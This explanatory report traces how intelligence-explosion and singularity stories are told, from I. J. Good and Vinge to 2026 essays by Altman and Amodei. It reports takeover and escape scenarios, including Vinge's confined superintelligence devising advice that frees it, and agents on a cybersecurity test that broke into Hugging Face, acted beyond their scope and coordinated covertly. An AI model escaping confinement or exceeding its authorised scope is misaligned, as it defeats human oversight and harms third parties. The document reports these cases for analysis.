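# Stories of an intelligence explosion and the singularity: how they are told, received and judged

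## What do "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" mean, and how did the ideas spread?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in machine intelligence, in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) designs a better one faster than the previous generation did. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so alien that no one can predict what comes next. Many writers expect an intelligence explosion to cause the singularity, and journalists often use the terms interchangeably, although a person can believe in either without the other. The British statistician I. J. Good set out the standard version of the intelligence explosion in the 1960s. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual word for what would follow. The ideas have since spread through a small futurist subculture, a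 non-profit institute, several popular books and the companies that now build AI systems.

Whether an intelligence explosion is likely is a separate question from why people believe in it, since people can be right for poor reasons or wrong despite being careful.

### Good's argument

Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, developed his argument in stages. In a 1959 report, in a passage that Stafforini has collected, he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, and it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more they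 could match the baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The version that everyone quotes comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later writers date to 1965. It grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his own note on the paper, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The argument takes up one paragraph:

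1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

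An article at Gizmodo introduces this passage as "a simple and elegant proof". The first three steps hold almost by definition, but the fourth does not follow from them. Step 3 yields one machine that is better at design than its makers, but it does not establish how hard the next improvement will be. If each advance uses up the easy ideas, the problems may get harder faster than the designers get smarter, and successive machines will improve only slowly or stop improving. To conclude that there will be an explosion, Good must also assume that each improvement makes the next one easy enough, a premise the passage omits.

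Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI who had co-founded an institute devoted to the subject, expressed the missing premise numerically. He compared the process to nuclear fission, where a chain reaction keeps growing only if each split atom causes more than one further split on average. Each improvement in intelligence would likewise have to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others, a single initial improvement leads to ten in all, and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1 others, the total passes 1,200 after fifty rounds and keeps growing. Good's paragraph doesn't establish whether the true figure is above or below 1. Even a figure above 1 would not determine how fast the process goes, since a round of improvement might take a day or a decade.

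Yudkowsky later wrote a long paper on the growth rates of what he called cognitive reinvestment, which means using intelligence to produce more intelligence. He called the subject an open problem in the heading of the last chapter. The philosopher David Thorstad has directed much of his critique at the same premise.

In his 1962 essay, Good conceded that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". In that case machines would be "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as information retrieval, and the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, but gave no argument for those odds. In a note he added that a real or artificial brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as large businesses and countries do. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems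 might be so intractable that even an excellent artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. These objections are as old as the argument, but the one-paragraph version that spread omitted them.

### Narrative, framing and forecast

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a date and a probability. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By January 2001, anyone could see that this forecast had failed.

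A narrative is an account that orders events into a beginning, a turning point and an end, with actors who matter to the outcome. In Good's narrative, humans invent things until they invent a machine too clever to be a mere tool, and after that machines do the inventing. Readers have a part too, because someone has to make sure the machine is docile. The narrative contains no date, so the failure of the forecast did not discredit it, and a later writer could keep the plot and supply a new year.

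Framing is the choice of which aspects of a matter to stress, and it shapes what people see as the problem and the remedy. Good began his paper with the claim that the "survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Readers who start from that sentence will see delay as the danger, while those who start from his proviso that the machine be docile will see haste as the danger, even though the five steps of the argument are the same. Nicholas Carr, a critic of technology, noted this change of emphasis in Rough Type's *The last invention*. Good, he remarked, wrote under the threat of nuclear war and looked to computers for rescue, whereas people now see their own demise in the same "last invention".

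### Three ideas under one word

The word "singularity" has caused more confusion than "intelligence explosion", because people use it for at least three ideas. Yudkowsky distinguished them in 2007 and described a core claim and a stronger claim for each.

The first is accelerating change. Its core claim is that people wrongly expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, because they overlook how technology helps people develop better technology, which speeds up change. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the leading advocate.

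Vinge represents the second idea, the event horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light escapes. Human brains have produced all technological progress so far. The core claim is that once something cleverer than a human being takes over, the future will differ in kind from the past and be stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. But the example also counts against the strong claim, because a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still make a good guess at who will win.

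The third is the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that if technology can improve on human intelligence, the improved minds will go on to improve the technology. These minds need not be machines. People with computer interfaces in their brains would probably use their new abilities to design better interfaces. The strong claim is that this feedback becomes a chain reaction, in which each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement, and that it produces superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, before it meets any physical limit.

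Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He cannot know what happens after that arrival if the event horizon is real, and progress will outpace his curve if the explosion is real, because the minds at work will run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The claims also need different evidence, since a chart of the falling price of computation supports accelerating change but is very little help in judging whether one improvement in a machine's intelligence sets off more than one other.

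Yudkowsky was irritated by writers who mashed the three meanings into "Singularity paste". He was more irritated by a fourth meaning, which he labelled apocalyptism and described as the dismissal of the whole subject as a religion for geeks. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a futurist group of the 1990s, had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky objected that nothing follows from this definition.

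His scheme is partisan, since he considered himself an advocate of the third school, and writers do not always fit into it. It still helps explain the history, because successive writers often used similar words to pass on different ideas.

### From coal to computers

The historian Henry Adams described something like a singularity decades before anyone had built an electronic computer. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he measured progress by the world's output of coal, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure for each earlier decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. Extending the curve forwards, he concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited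 power and would think in complexities that no earlier mind could imagine. He thought the mind would have to enter "a new phase subject to new laws".

Five years later, in a 1909 essay that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams tried to date the change. He supposed that history falls into phases, each lasting the square root of the length of the one before. The Mechanical Phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would therefore last about seventeen and a half years, to 1917, and an Ethereal Phase about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the end would come in about 2025. The calculation looks exact but is meaningless, because the result depends on the unit of time. If the Mechanical Phase is measured in months, the Electric Phase shrinks from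 seventeen years to five. Adams himself was more cautious, leaving the true formula to the physicists. He had also opened the earlier chapter with the remark that images are not arguments.

The philosopher Eric Steinhart calls Adams probably the first writer to describe a technological singularity. In Yudkowsky's terms, Adams described accelerating change and a version of the event horizon, but not an intelligence explosion, because in his account human minds drive all the acceleration and no machine designs its successor. He is better described as a forerunner than as a source, since the similarity between his essays and later ones is not evidence that the later authors had read him.

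The word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. In 1958 von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people's lives could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam's secondhand account is one sentence long and does not mention intelligent machines.

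Vinge brought machines into the idea of a singularity. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he described a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". There he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He told the journalist Kevin Kelly, in a remark preserved by Elon University, that he called it a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

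His fullest statement was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces might join people and computers so closely that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. A friendly critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been predicting such a breakthrough within thirty years for the past three decades. Vinge therefore gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

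Vinge's paper contains all three of Yudkowsky's ideas. It opens with the acceleration of technical progress and bases its predicted dates on the steady improvement of hardware. Vinge quoted Good's paragraph and called the runaway the essence of the matter. He also wrote that science-fiction authors had been the first to feel an "opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. But for Vinge, superhuman intelligence made the event a singularity. He thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind, which would only produce a glut of riches.

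Vinge distinguished between two kinds of superhuman intelligence, a distinction that later writers have often lost. He called a mind like ours that merely ran faster "weakly superhuman". To show that speed isn't everything, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in quality, and he considered it the better guide to what lay beyond the singularity. He thought even the weak kind would be hard to confine, because prisoners who thought a million times faster than their jailers would have years of their own time to devise advice that happened to set them free.

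Vinge also said that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it. This gave readers a way to check the premise missing from Good's argument. But Vinge also claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He allowed that people could still choose the initial conditions, as a small nudge can decide how an avalanche starts.

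### A movement and its institutions

Readers of Vinge called themselves "Singularitarians" before they had an organisation. An Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined the word in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. The Extropians were transhumanists, members of a movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and finite intelligence. "Singularitarian" soon came to mean an activist who works to bring a singularity about or to make it go well.

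In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote a creed for the activists, *The Singularitarian Principles*, which described the singularity as a secular event that was possible and beneficial, and that its adherents should work towards. In the same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to hasten the singularity, but within about eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. He turned from the problem of building a powerful AI to that of building a friendly one. He kept the plot of the story but changed what he asked its readers to do. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

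The movement also wrote its own history. The Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) traces the idea to the computer scientists of the Second World War, including Turing and von Neumann, but acknowledges that this is an important and dramatic place to begin, "if not entirely accurate". Linking the idea to these scientists lends it weight but adds no evidence for it.

Kurzweil reached a far larger public. His law of accelerating returns holds that an evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so the pace keeps rising. It also holds that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over and the overall curve keeps climbing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he applied the law to computing and predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He chose 2045 because, on his curves, the machine intelligence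 created that year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He repeated both dates in 2024. His method resembles Adams's, with computation per dollar in place of tons of coal, and has the same weakness. The quantity can be measured, but inferring from it what minds will be able to do requires a further assumption.

Kurzweil's singularity was also milder than Vinge's. He defined it as a period of change so rapid and deep that human life would be "irreversibly transformed". A period can be described, and Kurzweil described this one at length, including what would happen to business models and death. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who had understood this change and reflected on what it meant for their own life. This personal element helps explain why so many critics have read him in religious terms.

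In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, announced Singularity University, an unaccredited private institute at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. Its stated mission was to teach leaders to apply "exponential technologies" to humanity's grand challenges, through a ten-week programme and shorter courses for executives. Vinge lectured there in 2012. By then "singularity" could mean accelerating change alone, and a student could complete a course on solar power or genetics without having to consider a machine that designs its successor.

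### How the vocabulary changed

Meanwhile, the people most worried about Good's argument were giving up the word "singularity". In 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It said that Singularity University had taken over the Summit and that the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their names. The institute may also have wanted to look more like a research body and less like a movement. This is an inference, but Yudkowsky's complaints of 2007 make it plausible.

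The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an intellectual reason for avoiding the word "singularity". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the argument to many academics and technology executives, he explained that he preferred more exact terms because writers had used "singularity" in too many confused senses and the word had become associated with techno-utopian hope. "Superintelligence" refers to a kind of system, and people can discuss whether such a system is possible, or how to control it, without accepting any curve of technological progress or any claim about the limits of prediction. The change of term dropped Vinge's idea of an event horizon beyond which prediction fails. In its strong form, that idea rules out Bostrom's project, which was to reason about what a mind cleverer than ours would do.

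The term "takeoff", meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, let people discuss speed as a separate question. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, slow if it lasted decades or centuries, and moderate if it fell in between. The term was already in use in a long debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Both expected very fast change in the end, but Yudkowsky argued for a sudden jump driven by one system that improves itself, and Hanson for a more gradual process spread over many parties. Treating speed separately also made it easier to see combinations of views that the word "singularity" had obscured. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, has called an intelligence explosion "very likely" while predicting a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky came to think that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce a dangerous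 leap before recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors, which do the same in turn) had properly begun. However, asking whether takeoff will be fast or slow presupposes that it will happen.

The newest terms come from engineering. Researchers now speak of automating AI research, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, divides Good's single feedback loop into three. AI systems improve AI software in the first loop, chip technology in the second, and chip production in the third. Forethought thinks the software loop will probably be automated first and chip production last. Time lags are shortest for software, where each round requires training new models, and longest for chip production, where each round requires new factories. A "software" explosion would need only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion the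 first two, and a "full-stack" explosion all three.

This vocabulary improves on Good's in one respect. He defined his machine as better than every human being at every intellectual activity, but his argument requires only that it be better at designing machines. A system that could do AI research and nothing else would be enough to start the loop. The new terms also make the missing premise easier to examine in pieces, because returns might stay high in software and collapse in chip-making, or the reverse. They leave out superhumanity, which Vinge thought essential, and any picture of life afterwards. No statement comparable to Bostrom's explains why people in the field adopted them. The terms probably suit authors who want to measure progress towards the loop, and they sound less like prophecy to an employer or a government, but both explanations are guesses.

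Leaders of AI companies still use the word "singularity". In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", which said that AI had already passed the event horizon and that takeoff had begun. In July 2026 he said "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk made a similar claim that month. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that humanity is in its "foothills". Altman also said that there was no single decisive tipping point, only "one crazy exponential". In Yudkowsky's scheme, that view belongs to the accelerating change school, though Altman expresses it in terms from the other two schools. Vinge chose the word for a point beyond which nothing could be known, but these speakers use it to describe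 the present.

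## How do advocates tell the story today, and what do they ask for?

The executives who say the singularity is happening now tell one version of a story that other advocates tell differently. Nearly all of them agree that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and that progress speeds up as a result. They disagree about who the main actors are, how much time remains, which step is irreversible and what the audience should do. In the five most common versions, AI that improves AI brings abundance, kills everyone, decides a contest between states, continues progress that nobody can stop, or speeds up at a rate that people can still control. One person may tell two or three of these versions in a single essay, so they do not divide advocates into five camps.

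### Abundance

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is the best-known recent telling of the abundance version. He describes several loops that feed one another. Scientists use AI to do AI research faster, and might fit a decade of research into a year or a month. The money that AI earns pays for more data centres. Later, once people have built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots might run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories, and build more robots. The cost of intelligence would then fall towards the cost of electricity, and in the 2030s both intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant".

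In Altman's story, the AI industry is "building a brain for the world", while everyone else adapts and benefits. He says that agents that do real cognitive work arrived in 2025, that systems that reach novel insights would likely follow in 2026, and that robots that do physical tasks might follow in 2027. He believes the point of no return has already passed, writing that "we are past the event horizon". He therefore asks readers only to take up the new tools and soon start discussing what limits society wants to set. The industry has the harder tasks of solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people collectively want in the long run, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

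### Extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that the industry will fail at alignment and that nobody will survive the failure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Engineers grow a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs look right, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet read the system's goals off those numbers. The system may therefore end up with aims that only coincided with good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a far more capable mind pursuing almost any such aim would use up the matter and energy that people need to live, even if it hated no one.

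In this version, people direct events only until superintelligence exists, and the machine directs them afterwards. The authors decline to give a date. They use an ice cube in hot water to distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that it will melt, but nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. The first superintelligence is the point of no return because people would get no second attempt. An intelligence explosion would bring that moment closer, but the argument applies to any superintelligence, however slowly engineers develop it.

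Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a worldwide halt, under a treaty requiring international monitoring of concentrations of AI chips. They suggest a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and they want states to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by force. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made a looser demand in an open letter of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories.

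Some who fear extinction put the point of no return earlier, at the moment when recursive self-improvement begins, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026). If that is the irreversible step, regulators have to stop systems that are still worse than people at many things, before anyone has seen a superintelligence. In the same report the physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for AI safety for much of the past decade, compares the situation to a driver who floors the accelerator on the motorway with closed eyes. The comparison is less fatalistic than it sounds, because the driver can still open his eyes.

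### A race between states

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that established the current version of the story, in which AI development is a race. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that "we don't need to automate everything—just AI research". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person across intellectual work. He expected hundreds of millions of automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would solve robotics, speed up the other sciences and probably give its owner "a decisive military advantage".

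That advantage makes governments the main actors in the story. The United States and its allies compete with China, and AI companies matter largely because they hold secrets worth stealing. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and superintelligence likely by the end of the decade, so a lead of a few months might decide the outcome. The irreversible event in this story is a rival reaching superintelligence first. He asked his American readers to secure the laboratories against espionage, to build data centres at home or in allied countries, and to expect a government project to take over the work. He wanted a lead partly for safety, since a country comfortably ahead can spend some months on alignment.

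Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from nearly the same premise but recommend a different response. They agree that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, but rivals who expect this have a reason to threaten or attack beforehand. They want governments to share information about incidents, negotiate limits on destabilising development, and make clear whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research.

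Companies race too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American developers increasingly agree that progress may soon need to slow, but believe that no laboratory can slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by carrying on whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all stopped. The comparison fits a contest for revenue, but it fits the extinction version badly, because a developer who believes that winning would be fatal gains nothing by carrying on while the others stop. Developers would still have to trust each other, which is a serious problem but an easier one to solve. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, notes that four of the people who apparently cannot resist the arms race are also telling the public that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity, and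 asks what exactly prevents them from coordinating.

### Inevitable progress

Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible and regard attempts to restrain it as harmful, futile or both. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote the most widely read statement of their view, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). In his account, markets and technology form a machine that spirals upwards without end. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement, had gone further the year before and derived the growth of intelligence from thermodynamics. In both accounts, an impersonal process drives events, and individuals can join or obstruct it.

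In the accelerationist version, delay causes the irreversible loss, because people die of diseases that more advanced technology would have cured. This story has no deadline or future point of no return. Andreessen called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been stopped from existing, "a form of murder". He asked readers to build and to stop treating precaution as a virtue. But if regulation can cost lives by delaying AI, progress is not strictly inevitable. An accelerationist can consistently reply that the outcome is fixed and only the speed is open. That would still concede most of what someone needs to argue for slowing AI down.

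People who fear the technology also talk of inevitability. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A rite of passage is a trial the young must go through and normally survive, so the image makes refusal look childish while leaving open how well humanity will do. It suits a writer who both builds AI and worries about it.

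### A process that people can pace

By September Amodei was arguing that at least the speed was a matter of choice. Employees of AI companies had already said in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Two days later Notebookcheck counted 1,293 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and stressed that it was for preparation for future coordination, not a slower pace now.

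Amodei (2026) did call for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He wrote that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

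The actors in his plan are companies first and governments later:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic undertook to do this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
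3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported the call for a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable account of how the extra time would be used. It also means that the right time to slow down comes late, when the systems are already dangerous enough to be informative, which leaves little time to act if they improve as fast as he says.

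In November Amodei turned the plan into proposals for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to separate these reasons. Mowshowitz argues that if Amodei objects to a pause because China would not join, he should favour one that bound everybody. If he would oppose even that, he should say so, and his case would then rest entirely on his belief that safe development is possible. Amodei promises to stop if he no longer believes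 this, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how he would notice.

Pacing also assumes that the process can be slowed, and that somebody will slow it before the feedback becomes too fast. Altman's event horizon, taken literally, would rule this out, since nothing that crosses one comes back. Yet Altman replied to the September essay, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Either he had changed his mind since June 2025 or he had never meant the metaphor to imply that there was no way back.

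### Two texts side by side

Altman's essay and the paper by Chan and colleagues describe the same loop fifteen months apart, in very different styles. Pachocki, Altman's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper, as did Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Altman opens with two borrowed metaphors, "event horizon" and "takeoff". An event horizon hides whatever lies beyond it, yet Altman goes on to describe the 2030s, when people will still love their families and "swim in lakes". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, a critic of such predictions, takes "event horizon" to mean that AI can already improve itself autonomously. He rejects that claim in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and Altman's later paragraphs partly support him. Altman concedes there that today's tools are not the same as a system that updates its own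 code with complete autonomy, and calls them a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". His first sentence is therefore much stronger than his considered view, although "larval" still implies that the tools will develop into such a system unless something prevents it.

Chan and colleagues keep Good's word "explosion" and define it as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Most of their other images, such as feedback loops, frictions and bottlenecks, come from engineering. They name four frictions: improvements get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time.

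The image an advocate chooses affects what is being predicted. Altman says that progress follows "one smooth curve", an exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. For Chan and colleagues, the outcome depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which plays much the same part as the multiplier in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the growing supply of automated researchers just offsets the growing difficulty of the problems, and software improves at a constant percentage rate, that is, exponentially. So Altman's smooth exponential, taken literally, is the borderline case in which no explosion occurs. However, he also writes of a decade's research in a month, which would require a steeper curve, and he does not say what quantity his curve measures.

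The tenses also differ. Altman describes the takeoff in the present perfect, as something that has happened, and then predicts confidently that the rate of progress "will keep accelerating". He hedges ("may", "maybe", "probably") mostly about dates and particular inventions, and seldom about the direction of change. Chan and colleagues use the present tense for what AI systems already do, "could" for the explosion and "should" for policymakers. But they write, without a "could", that AI is "on track" to take over most of this research within a few years.

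Altman concedes that his predictions may sound crazy, but says that in 2020 a description of 2025 would probably have sounded crazier. This shows that sounding crazy is weak evidence against a forecast, but it is not evidence for his. His promise of "intelligence too cheap to meter" echoes Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who wrongly predicted in 1954 that electricity would become too cheap to meter. Altman accepts that some things will go badly, but he expects society to learn and adapt quickly. This assumes that people will still be able to learn from the mistakes, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

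Chan and colleagues describe in some detail how they might be wrong. They use estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress would rise tenfold in roughly a year and a half. But the 90% intervals are wide, and for two of the three subfields they extend below 1, which would mean no explosion. They add that the historical data may overstate *r*, because computing power grew at the same time and may explain some of the progress. They also note that their equations, extended far enough, imply infinite progress in finite time, which is impossible.

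None of this weakens their recommendations much, because they rest on the size of the stakes as well as the probability of an explosion. A known weakness of such arguments is that a large enough catastrophe can justify action at almost any probability. The authors limit this problem by putting measurement first. They want companies to report how much research AI performs, how fast algorithms improve and where the bottlenecks lie. These reports would cost comparatively little if no explosion came, and they could show that the authors had been too worried. Powers to halt research would be harder to justify on the same evidence, and the authors warn that a government might abuse them to slow every company except a favoured one.

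News coverage dropped some of the paper's hedges. The paper ends by warning that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Axios titled its report *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026). The title replaces the explosion, which may never happen, with AI starting to improve itself, which on a loose reading it has already done.

### Alarm, hope or plainness

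Advocates who want the public to take the danger seriously disagree about which tone works best. One argument for alarm is that an expert who expects a catastrophe but writes calmly about challenges misleads readers about what he thinks, and they take his calm as evidence that the risk is modest. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanks Altman for publishing his thoughts but objects that Altman is trying to persuade people that everything will be fine when "the default" is that it will not. Alarm also suits Yudkowsky and Soares's demand for international control of computer chips, which hardly anyone would accept to avert a moderate risk.

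Alarm has drawbacks, including for the people who are alarmed. Klainerman calls confident predictions of doom irresponsible and expects them to produce a moralising movement like climate activism. Telling the story as a race carries another danger. Aschenbrenner mentions superintelligence's "untold powers of destruction" in the same sentence as its military advantage, and a government that believes him about the destruction may want the advantage even more. When Amodei asked for a slower pace, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins".

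Those who prefer hope argue that frightened people need something to work towards. In his January essay, Amodei explained that he had earlier described a good future to give people something inspiring to fight for. His September essay begins with cures and abundance, and with his father, who died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. In November he added a more philosophical reason, that people who picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" ask only whether to build it and overlook that the risk depends on how developers build it. The fasterplease article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* similarly treats Altman's title as an attempt to persuade, since it presents superintelligence as big but manageable and even mundane. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's hopeful openings the most frustrating part of his essays, because Amodei asserts that things can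 go well without arguing for it. The complaint seems fair for the November introduction, where Amodei shows that choices affect the risk but not that the right choices would make it "very small".

A third group tries to avoid drama. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* sets aside the "pyrotechnic narratives" of *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* to discuss the mechanism behind them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two readings of the same facts. Some observers see researchers' use of AI as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see a tool comparable to a spreadsheet or a modern programming language. This approach is attractive because people with very different expectations can agree on a next step. For example, an official who thinks an explosion is unlikely can still want to know how much of a company's research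 is done by AI.

When advocates write plainly, readers have to supply the feeling themselves, and they may supply more or less than the writers intended. The pacing letter contains a measured request for tools, but Mowshowitz told his readers that it showed "unmistakably" that many employees were "terrified". Descriptions of the Hugging Face incident vary in the same way. Chan and colleagues write that about 1,200 agents acted outside their intended scope and coordinated over a makeshift message board, while Amodei writes of a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. His version is easier to remember, but he attributes to the agents a loyalty that the events alone do not establish.

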